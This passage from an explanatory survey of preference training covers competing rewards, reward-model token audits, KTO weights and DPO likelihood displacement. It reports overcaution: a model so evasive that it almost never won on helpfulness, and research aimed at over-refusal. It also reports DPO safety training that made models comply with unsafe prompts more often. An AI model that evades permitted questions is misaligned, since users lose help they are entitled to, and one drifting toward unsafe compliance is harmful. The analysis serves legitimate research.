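The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters and had a larger model compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the new model won about 34% of the comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, which means it won 75% of those that weren't ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so it became less harmful without clearly becoming less helpful.

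Two further tests changed one part of the formula at a time:

| Penalty below zero | Curve above zero | Harmlessness wins, excluding ties | Helpfulness wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Flattened | 75% | 52% |
| Normal | Flattened | 88% | 7% |
| Doubled | Straight | 65% | 60% |

The model without the extra penalty on harm was more evasive than the model with it, the opposite of what one might expect. It avoided questions so often that it almost never won on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed this evasiveness in its responses but don't explain why the normal penalty caused it. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, and such a large swing from one change makes it hard to predict what the same formula would do in another model.

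The fixed threshold at zero is likely to cause problems. The same harmlessness reward can correspond to different levels of safety for different prompts, so some safe responses may fall on the steep side of the threshold and some harmful ones on the flat side. Wang and colleagues' reference responses and the cost model's zero both address this problem.

### Competing rewards and over-refusal

A more recent attempt to reduce over-refusal changes how the model reasons before it answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that safety-trained models rarely explore an unsafe reading of a harmful prompt in their reasoning, and that when they do, the final answer tends to become unsafe too. Kim and Kumar thought a model would better distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones if it could think through the unsafe reading and still return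 to a safe answer.

The competition in the title is between the model's reasoning and its final answer. On harmful prompts, the model earns a reward for harmful reasoning, capped at 0.3, and a reward for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns a reward for helpfulness alone. This part resembles Meta's rule for tagged prompts, because the developer sorts the prompts in advance and never weighs helpfulness against harm within one answer.

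Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text failed at first. The model quickly learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to ordinary prompts and made the model's answers there less helpful. Kim and Kumar fixed this by applying each reward only to its own part of the text.

They then measured how often the model resisted attacks and how often it complied with harmless requests that looked dangerous, and combined the two rates into one score. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930. A similar model trained only on its final answers scored 0.892, and one trained on the combined total scored 0.910. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model, trained by a related method, scored 0.909.

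That score is a poor measure of balance. It is a quadratic mean, which squares both rates, averages them and takes the square root. A model that refused everything would have rates of 1 and 0 and still score 0.71, whereas multiplying the rates would give it zero. The improvement is promising for a small model. But Kim and Kumar rewarded harmful reasoning only on harmful prompts, so it is less certain that exploring unsafe readings made the model more willing to answer harmless ones. The method also produces harmful text in the reasoning, which a public service would have to hide from users.

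### Human judgment and developer policy

Annotators supplied the labels behind Llama 2's safety and helpfulness scores, but Meta decided how to weigh the two scores against each other. It tagged the risky prompts, set the threshold and removed the pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response. It also told the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. A rule that gives safety absolute priority on risky prompts closely follows that instruction, and is little evidence of what annotators would have chosen without the instruction.

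OpenAI's rule is even more clearly a policy choice. The safety score measures compliance with a written document, and the researchers chose to multiply the two scores. They could also have used h × s², which would make safety count for more. In the four-response example, the careful partial answer gets the highest score with any exponent on s between about 0.5 and 10, so a preference for careful answers doesn't show that 1 is the right exponent.

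The human reviewers' choices are some evidence that people approve of the outcome. Reviewers rated responses for safety and helpfulness and also chose the one that better balanced the two, and they preferred the safe-completion models by a clear margin. But their instructions encouraged them to look for that balance. The new models' responses were also both safer and more helpful on average, so reviewers could have preferred them with almost any weight on harm.

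OpenAI could use the same kind of data to test the rule itself, by selecting the conflicting pairs and checking whether the product predicts the reviewers' choices better than a weighted sum does. The two rules differ in how much a flaw lowers the combined score. If a passage lowers safety by 0.1, a weighted sum takes the same amount off every response's score, while the product takes 0.09 off a response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and only 0.02 off one with a helpfulness of 0.2. If reviewers' judgments followed the product, they would penalize the same dangerous passage more heavily in a good answer than in a poor one, a pattern that some of the psychology research on mixtures of good and bad also suggests.

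## What ten open reward models do with positive and negative words

A rule for combining safety and helpfulness scores can only work if the scores differ between a bad response and a worse one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used single-word responses to examine how finely ten openly available reward models score good and bad answers.

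Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty on the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a language model reads text, including words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 of them and Llama 3 about 128,000.

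Results varied even between two models from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for rape and murder. The one based on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to code fragments.

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. Skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, ranged from 0.07 to 1.76. We can learn little about harm from this skew, because most tokens make no sense as answers to the question. Ordinary preference data would not teach a reward model which of two code fragments is the worse answer.

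### Steeper among the good words

A second analysis used only words with a clear emotional value. Experts had rated the words in one of its lists from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). For each model, Christian and colleagues fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. The slope of each line is how much the reward changes for each point of sentiment. If the slope were 0.6 for positive words and 0.2 for negative ones, moving from +1 to +4 would add 1.8 to the reward, while moving from −4 to −1 would add 0.6.

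The slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the prompt asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest". When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, as they should. On average, the slope was then steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this.

On the first two prompts, the models show the opposite of negativity bias, which would give bad words extra force. But if they simply distinguished less finely among bad words, they would do so even when the "worst" prompt called for a bad one. On average they did not, so they may distinguish more finely among words that suit the question than among words that don't. This conclusion is tentative because only half the models showed the reversal.

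Word frequency could also contribute to the sentiment slopes. Common words scored higher in all ten models under the "best" prompt, and positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones. The researchers adjusted for sentiment when they measured the effect of frequency, but they fitted the sentiment slopes without adjusting for frequency.

Scores on the "worst" prompt were also not the reverse of scores on the "best" prompt. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both, and many tokens scored badly on both.

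### Agreement with human rankings

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items, including sliced bread and freedom of the press. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a similar question, which asked for the greatest thing, person or concept.

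The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair counts as concordant if both rankings put the same item first, and as discordant if they don't. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four items make six pairs, so if two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2.

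Across all the items, the average τ between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Agreement with people was lower among the hundred items that people ranked highest (τ = 0.19, or about 60% of pairs) and lower still among the hundred they ranked lowest (τ = 0.08, or about 54%). Guessing would give 50%. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

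The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 items, τ has a standard error of about 0.07, so for a single model the difference of 0.11 would be barely larger than its standard error. Averaging over ten models helps only a little, because they ranked the same items and their rankings tend to agree. The human ranking may also be less reliable at the bottom. Some items had thousands of comparisons and others had as few as six, and the low agreement could partly come from people's uncertainty about which of two terrible things is worse.

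### Is the question put to raters to blame?

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may distinguish less finely among bad responses because developers ask raters to pick the better response rather than the worse one. Raters looking for merits would give more detailed information about good responses than about bad ones, leaving the reward model least sensitive to differences among harmful responses. The idea draws on research into how choosing differs from rejecting, although the best-known result, Shafir's custody problem, has failed to replicate.

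The audit can't test this suggestion, because it examined finished models and never varied the question. The human ranking doesn't help either, because people on EloEverything choose which item they rank *higher*. If positive wording blurs judgments of bad things, it should have blurred that ranking too.

The training data raise a more basic problem. Three of the ten models come from the developer Skywork, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the 81,973 preference pairs behind its first models. (A later version of the set has about 77,000.)

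| Who supplied the judgments | Pairs | How one response became the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another of the ten reward models | 59,539 | Higher ArmoRM score |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | GPT-4's judgment |
| People | 7,221 | Higher human score for helpfulness |
| People | 6,709 | Refusal for harmful prompts, compliance for harmless ones |

AI models supplied 83% of these labels. Even for the pairs with human judgments, the preferred response came from a rule applied to scores or categories, not from a person comparing the two responses. The wording of a question to raters could still have had some influence through ArmoRM, which was trained on earlier data, but it is unlikely to be the main cause for the Skywork models.

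The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Every pair in it compares a refusal with an answer that complies, so the reward model learns when to refuse, but no pair compares a harmful answer with a worse one. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs that ArmoRM labeled concern mathematics or coding. A reward model trained on this mix has little chance to learn that some answers are more harmful than others, whatever the wording of the question.

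Changing the question can affect a learned reward in other settings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a driving game. In one experiment they changed only the question, to encourage people to judge either the points a vehicle collected or how good its decisions were. People's choices moved towards the intended criterion, but the change was statistically significant only for some criteria in some versions of the game. The questions in this experiment directed people to different criteria, whereas "better" and "worse" are opposite ends of the same one.

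Researchers could test this directly by training two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs, one with "better" labels and the other with "worse" labels, and comparing how accurately they rank harmful responses. Anthropic's harmlessness workers chose the more harmful reply, but they worked on different prompts from the helpfulness workers, so that data can't isolate the effect of asking for the worse reply instead of the better one.

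### When coarseness at the bottom matters

Even if a reward model does lose detail about bad responses, the trained policy might change very little. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of three responses: a refusal with a reward of 2, and two harmful answers with rewards of −4 and −5. With the drift penalty β at 1, the best policy gives the two harmful answers 0.25% and 0.09% of the time. If a coarser reward model scored both at −4.5, each would appear 0.15% of the time. The total barely changes because both answers score far below the refusal. Relatedly, Christian and colleagues say that a skew towards a few high scores may suit RLHF, which mostly depends on telling the best responses apart.

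The loss of detail matters more when everything the policy is likely to write is harmful, since training then has to favor the least bad option. It also matters to a developer who limits the average harmfulness of responses or gives extra weight to the worst ones. But responses that are both helpful and harmful may be the more common danger. They can score near the top, where these models are supposedly most sensitive.

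Scores for single words can't show how the models treat harmful responses. "War" is a negative word but a harmless answer to a question about the worst thing in the world, while a recipe for poison may contain no negative words. The researchers also searched for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, but they did not formally test the framing effect on these longer sequences.

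### What the reward model inherits

Developers build reward models from language models, so some of a reward model's reactions to words may predate any preference data. The same group explored this possibility in a later study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten leading reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The difference reversed on the negative prompts. The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, including versions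 not trained to follow instructions.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. On a different dataset, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together, and that amount did not close the gap between either of them and a model based on Qwen, Alibaba's language model. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's language ability.

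This is good evidence that preference data do not fully overwrite what the language models learned earlier. It does not explain the difference in slopes, because the later study compared kinds of values, not sensitivity to positive and negative words. Researchers could look for the same difference in the language models' own word probabilities before preference training. If the slope for positive words were already steeper there, raters would have contributed little to the difference.

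### Low scores for names of social groups

Some of the lowest scores in the 2025 audit went to names of groups of people. In the Llama-based model that put "freedom" first, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token. On EloEverything, people ranked "Black people" about 200th of the 7,530 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

Several of these groups' names also scored very low as answers to "the worst thing ever", where a model that had learned to rate the groups as bad should have scored them highly. When Christian and colleagues added each token's scores for the "best" and "worst" prompts, the tokens with the lowest totals in one Gemma-based model included "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "Whites". The models seem to penalize the mention of a group, whatever the question.

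The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. Group names appear often in hateful or unsafe text, which raters and developers reject, and less often in the preferred responses. Suppose a name appears only in the rejected response in 300 pairs and only in the preferred response in 50. A Bradley-Terry model with the name as its only feature would give it a penalty of ln(300/50), or about 1.8. A model that also used the context could learn to penalize the insult and not the name, but a one-word answer provides no context.

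Hate speech detectors make similar, well-documented errors, which makes the explanation plausible. But developers rarely document their training data well enough for anyone to trace a score to its source, and the pretrained model could also have contributed. If the explanation is right, the reward models are applying the harm penalty to harmless words, and a policy trained on these scores might avoid talking about the people that harmlessness training was partly meant to protect.

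### Runs of negative verdicts in automated judges

A reward model scores each response separately, so earlier responses don't affect the score. A language model acting as a judge may work through many items in one conversation, with its earlier verdicts still in view. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether those verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged each item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. Those verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split.

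Verdicts on the same items shifted by an average of 16.9 percentage points after mostly negative earlier verdicts and 11.1 after mostly positive ones, a ratio of 1.52. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Verdicts shifted most on items where a model was already undecided. Temkit concludes that a negative history has a stronger effect, and reports that even a balanced history pushed the models towards "no".

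The size of the shift is clearer than its direction. The ratio of 1.52 compares absolute changes, so it would be the same whichever way the verdicts moved. By the paper's definition, a negative bias score after a mostly negative history means a shift *away* from "no", but the results section describes it as a shift towards "no". In a follow-up that recorded two models' probabilities on the code questions, every kind of history tested, including the mostly negative one, made "yes" more likely. The study is therefore evidence that negative histories have a larger effect, but not yet that a run of rejections leads to more rejections.

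Temkit also tried to find out why the two kinds of history differ. A model might favor the word "no", or it might favor rejection itself. Asking "Should this code be rejected?" instead of "Is this code production-ready?" separates the two, because "no" then means approval. One model's results leaned towards the first explanation and the other's towards the second, but with only 21 items, neither result was statistically significant. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether people judging the same sequence would drift more or less than the models.

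Of the three tasks, the forum comment task is the closest to judging harm for preference data, and its overall effect was small and statistically uncertain. But a judge that labels thousands of responses in long conversations could pass such shifts on to a reward model, especially for borderline harms. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the problem but costs more per label.

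## Training losses that weigh good and bad responses differently

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labeled responses. The training loss then determines how much a bad example counts relative to a good one. One prediction from the psychology research was that a loss would train better models if it penalized bad outputs more heavily than it rewarded good ones. KTO is the natural method for testing this because its loss is based on prospect theory and has separate weights for good and bad examples.

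### A loss built on prospect theory

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train the policy on single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. They measure how far training has moved a response with an implied reward:

r = ln(the policy's probability of the response / the starting model's probability of it).

If training has made a response ten times likelier, r is 2.3, and if it has made it ten times rarer, r is −2.3. Each response then gets a value:

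- desirable: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- undesirable: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and z₀ is the reference point. The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable response and λ_U − v for an undesirable one. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace prospect theory's single loss-aversion coefficient.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function because the power curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gambles made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 0 and λ_U is 1, an undesirable response starts with a loss of 0.50. Lowering its log probability by 10 reduces the loss by 0.23, to 0.27, but lowering it from 30 below the start to 40 below reduces the loss by only 0.03.

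The reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of everything the policy might write, which equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Computing it exactly would require sampling many responses during training. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. A policy that raises the probability of many responses at once also raises z₀, so it gains little. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered scores by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

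KTO applies λ_U to every response labeled undesirable, whatever its implied reward. This differs from human loss aversion, which in prospect theory gives extra weight to any outcome below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the two to coincide by the end of training, when undesirable responses should all have negative rewards, but acknowledge that they can differ before then.

### Equal weights did best

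Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, the feature people most associate with prospect theory. It does keep the theory's reference point and flattening curve.

When a dataset has more examples of one kind than of the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

lies between 1 and 1.5. Suppose a company has 9,000 responses with a thumbs-up and 1,000 with a thumbs-down. With λ_D at 1, the rule gives a λ_U between 6 and 9. That looks like an enormous aversion to bad responses, but it only makes up for their scarcity, and the good responses together still count for as much or slightly more.

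To see what the weights do when the classes are equal, the researchers trained a model derived from Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. They held λ_U at 1 and varied λ_D:

| Desirable weight λ_D | Undesirable weight divided by desirable weight | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
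| 0.75 | 1.33 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.1 |

The top row is closest to Tversky and Kahneman's human coefficient of 2.25, and it has by far the lowest score on BIG-Bench Hard. The model scored 46.3 before KTO, so this setting made it considerably worse. The second row is close to the lower human estimates from later reviews, with little loss in score.

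The table supports equal weights more strongly than extra weight on desirable examples. A λ_D of 1.33 is within the recommended range, yet it scored 7 points below equal weights on BIG-Bench Hard. The recommendation is partly based on other experiments that used unbalanced samples from three different datasets, where an effective ratio of 4 to 3 in favor of desirable examples worked best. For unbalanced samples of UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1 to 1. The table also has only one score per setting, and the weights that severely reduced performance on one test slightly improved it on another, so small differences between rows mean little.

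All three tests measure capability. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that desirable examples matter more because success on most benchmarks depends more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones. They add that the reverse weighting may work better for a task like preventing toxicity, but they don't present this as a result. A convincing test of this would involve training models at several weights and counting both harmful answers and over-refusals.

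The researchers also tried to emphasize mistakes by replacing the KTO curve with a logarithmic one, as in DPO, on which the loss keeps growing as an example gets worse instead of leveling off. Scores fell by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 11.0 on GSM8K. One likely reason is that preference data contain many wrong labels. An example that conflicts strongly with what the policy has learned has little influence under KTO but the most influence under the logarithmic curve. KTO's leveling off could be a weakness with harmful responses, however, because a policy that strongly favors one will learn little when it is labeled undesirable.

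### The weights as a voting threshold

The weights have a more direct meaning when raters disagree about the same response. Suppose a share p of them mark it desirable and the rest mark it undesirable. A step in one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' proofs implies that these labels favor raising the response's probability only if

p × λ_D > (1 − p) × λ_U,

which means that p has to exceed λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, a simple majority is enough. If λ_U is three times λ_D, the response needs the approval of more than 75% of raters.

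In the earlier example with three responses, 80 raters liked a detailed but dangerous answer and 20 considered it a disaster. If KTO weighted desirable and undesirable examples equally, it would favor that answer. If the weight on undesirable examples (λ_U) were more than four times the weight on desirable ones (λ_D), KTO would favor suppressing the answer. The ratio of the weights therefore determines how large a minority must be to block a response, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward has no equivalent setting.

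How strongly people object still makes no difference, although Ethayarajh and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples with extreme ratings when such ratings exist. They also concede that siding with the majority when people disagree, as KTO does with equal weights, conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Does DPO push harder on the rejected response?

DPO has no separate weights, but several papers argue that its loss emphasizes bad responses anyway. Let x₁ be the policy's probability of the preferred response divided by the starting model's probability of it, and let x₂ be the same ratio for the rejected response. Both equal 1 when training begins. The DPO loss on the pair is

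L = −ln σ(β ln x₁ − β ln x₂) = −ln( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ).

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, calculated how sensitive this loss is to each ratio:

∂L/∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / (x₁ (x₁^β + x₂^β))

∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

In DPO, x₁ and x₂ are the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses relative to their values at the start of training. The loss's sensitivity to x₁ divided by its sensitivity to x₂ is x₂/x₁, which starts at 1. Once the preferred response has become twice as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the ratio is 0.1/2, or 0.05, so the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the rejected response. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO learns what to avoid faster than it learns what to write. *SGDPO* (2025) derives the same ratio and draws a similar conclusion.

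The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on measuring changes in x₁ and x₂ by subtraction. Lowering x₂ by 0.05, from 0.1 to 0.05, halves the probability of the rejected response. Raising x₁ by 0.05, from 2 to 2.05, makes the preferred response only 2.5% likelier. It is hardly surprising that the larger proportional change has a larger effect. In logarithms, the sensitivities are

∂L/∂(ln x₁) = −β x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

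∂L/∂(ln x₂) = +β x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

At every point in training, doubling the probability of the preferred response lowers the loss exactly as much as halving the probability of the rejected one.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which neither measure describes. *InfoPO* (2025) derives the gradient for these parameters and finds two terms, one for each response, that share a weight and are each divided by the probability of their own response. It argues that the rejected response's term becomes extremely large as that response's probability approaches zero. But a language model computes probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates a raw score for each token and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes the gradient of a very small probability very small too, which largely offsets the division by that probability. If each response is a single token, DPO's gradient raises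 the preferred token's raw score and lowers the rejected token's by exactly the same amount.

Like the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, DPO pushes harder on pairs ranked in the wrong order than on pairs ranked correctly, but this asymmetry doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. With a margin of 2 (after multiplying by β), the slope of the loss is 0.88 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0.12 for a correctly ranked one. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as a form of loss aversion, with the rejected response as the reference point. The extra weight doesn't depend on harm, so a ranking mistake about grammar would get as much of it as one about poison by the same margin.

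### When both responses become rarer

The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's, so training can lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 if the preferred response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. It falls further, to 0.49, if the preferred response becomes a tenth as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero satisfies the objective whatever happens to the preferred one. In measurements from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

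When the preferred response's probability falls during training, other responses become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It does no damage if the responses that gain probability mean the same thing as the preferred one. But when the researchers trained small models on single prompts with one-token answers, the gains often went to answers with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

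The explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model summarizes the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, and has another vector for each token. A token's raw score is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the summary in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and what remains may have little to do with saying no.

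Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vector for "No" is (2, 0), for "Never" (2, 2) and for "Yes" (−2, −1), where the first number represents refusal and the second emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2), which reduces emphasis and leaves refusal unchanged. Adding this difference to the summary vector changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
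|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 0 | 42% |
| Never | 5% | −4 | 0.05% |
| Yes | 15% | +2 | 58% |

The policy now prefers "No" to "Never" far more strongly, as the label required, and its most likely answer is "Yes". (Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

Razin and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen with safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and had each of two fairly safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write two responses per prompt. They always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

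In this experiment, whenever one response refused and the other complied, the refusal was labeled as better. Preference pairs can't give harm a higher weight than that. But in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and preferring one refusal to another teaches a model little about whether to refuse. A developer can therefore collect labels that weigh harm far above helpfulness and still end up with a more compliant model.

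To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score. Let S₊ be the sum of the model's summary vectors over the tokens of the preferred response and S₋ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊,

which is higher when the two responses look more alike to the model. In tests on general preference data, it predicted how far the preferred responses would fall, while simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, did not. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but improved refusal rates less.

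The experiment used two small models and a narrow set of prompts, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following. But pairs whose two responses have similar outcomes are common in safety data, and made up most of Meta's safety data for Llama 2. Meta used those pairs to train reward models, not for DPO, so the result doesn't apply to Llama 2 itself, but a developer who reused such data for DPO could get the same result.

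More recent losses limit how far training can suppress a rejected response. *SLIME*, by Afanasyev and Iov (2026), adds a reward for keeping the preferred response likely and a penalty for making individual tokens of the rejected response too unlikely. They argue that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing everything in them damages the model's general command of language. They report better scores than DPO on two tests of general response quality. Their approach conflicts with the idea that bad examples should get extra weight, at least when "bad" means only that another response was better.

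### Training on bad responses alone

If suppressing rejected responses is risky even when each is paired with a preferred one, training on rejected responses alone should be worse. Without a preferred response, the DPO loss becomes ln(1 + x₂^β), which training can always lower further by making the rejected response less likely. With β at 0.1, even after a response has become ten billion times less likely than at the start, the gradient with respect to its log-probability is still about 18% of its original size. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as "catastrophic unlearning", in which a model loses so much ability that it becomes useless.

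They nevertheless wanted to train on harmful responses alone, because they had found that many preferred responses in existing datasets were also toxic. Their method compares each human-labeled bad response with several responses that the model itself wrote. The loss falls when the model's own responses become more likely on average and the bad one becomes less likely, so the model learns what to favor as well as what to avoid. They tested this on about 14,000 prompts from Peking University's data and report that it produced less harmful responses than strong alternative methods, with comparable quality. The human-labeled responses were all negative examples, but the model also learned from acceptable responses, some of which the researchers had obtained by adding moral instructions to the prompt.

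Duan and colleagues cite Rozin and Royzman's review for the claim that people can identify bad examples more readily than good ones. The review only weakly supports this claim, because having more words for pain than for pleasure doesn't make people better at labeling harmful text. Peking University's annotators also agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness.

Negative-only training has worked better in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times per round. They gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, then trained some models only on the correct attempts and others only on the incorrect ones. The table gives the percentages of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt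 and at least once in 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
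| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct attempts weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on mistakes improved single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as training on both mistakes and successes. Training only on successes made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, because it kept repeating solutions it had already found. A second model, Qwen3-4B, improved when trained only on mistakes but not when trained only on successes. The AIME results are less reliable than they appear because that test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

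The difference comes from how each update redistributes probability. Suppose a model choosing the next step of a solution assigns 50% probability to a wrong step, 40% to one valid step and 10% to another. Penalizing the wrong step changes their raw scores in proportion to −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so the scores of both valid steps rise. Rewarding the more common valid step changes the scores in proportion to −0.20, +0.24 and −0.04, so the other valid step's score falls along with the wrong step's.

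Zhu and colleagues' model didn't break down in the way Duan and colleagues would have predicted, because the push against a wrong step is proportional to the step's probability and so fades as the step becomes rare. The model also trains only on its own latest attempts, so a mistake is no longer penalized once the model stops making it. The DPO-style loss works on a fixed set of bad responses, and with β at 0.1 its push shrinks only with the tenth root of the probability.

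The setting in the last row of the table, which gives each incorrect attempt ten times the weight of a correct one, had the best overall results. If 63 of 100 attempts are correct, the incorrect ones together count for about six times as much. This is the strongest support in these experiments for penalizing bad outputs more heavily, and it appears to contradict KTO's result that equal weights do best. Both results can be right because the two methods differ in many ways. KTO's experiments used a fixed dataset in which "undesirable" often meant only second best, whereas here the incorrect answers were definitely wrong and came from the model being trained. Zhu and colleagues limit their recommendation to models that already have strong abilities, because penalizing mistakes only helps if the remaining options include good ones.

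It is less clear that this would carry over to harm. In mathematics, solving a problem once in 256 attempts is a success. But a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of responses has a 92% chance of giving at least one in 256 responses. For safety, a developer therefore wants all responses to be acceptable, and variety for its own sake has little value. Programs also can't check for most harms, and penalizing a good response by mistake would push the model away from it just as effectively as from a bad one.

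### Near misses teach more than obvious errors

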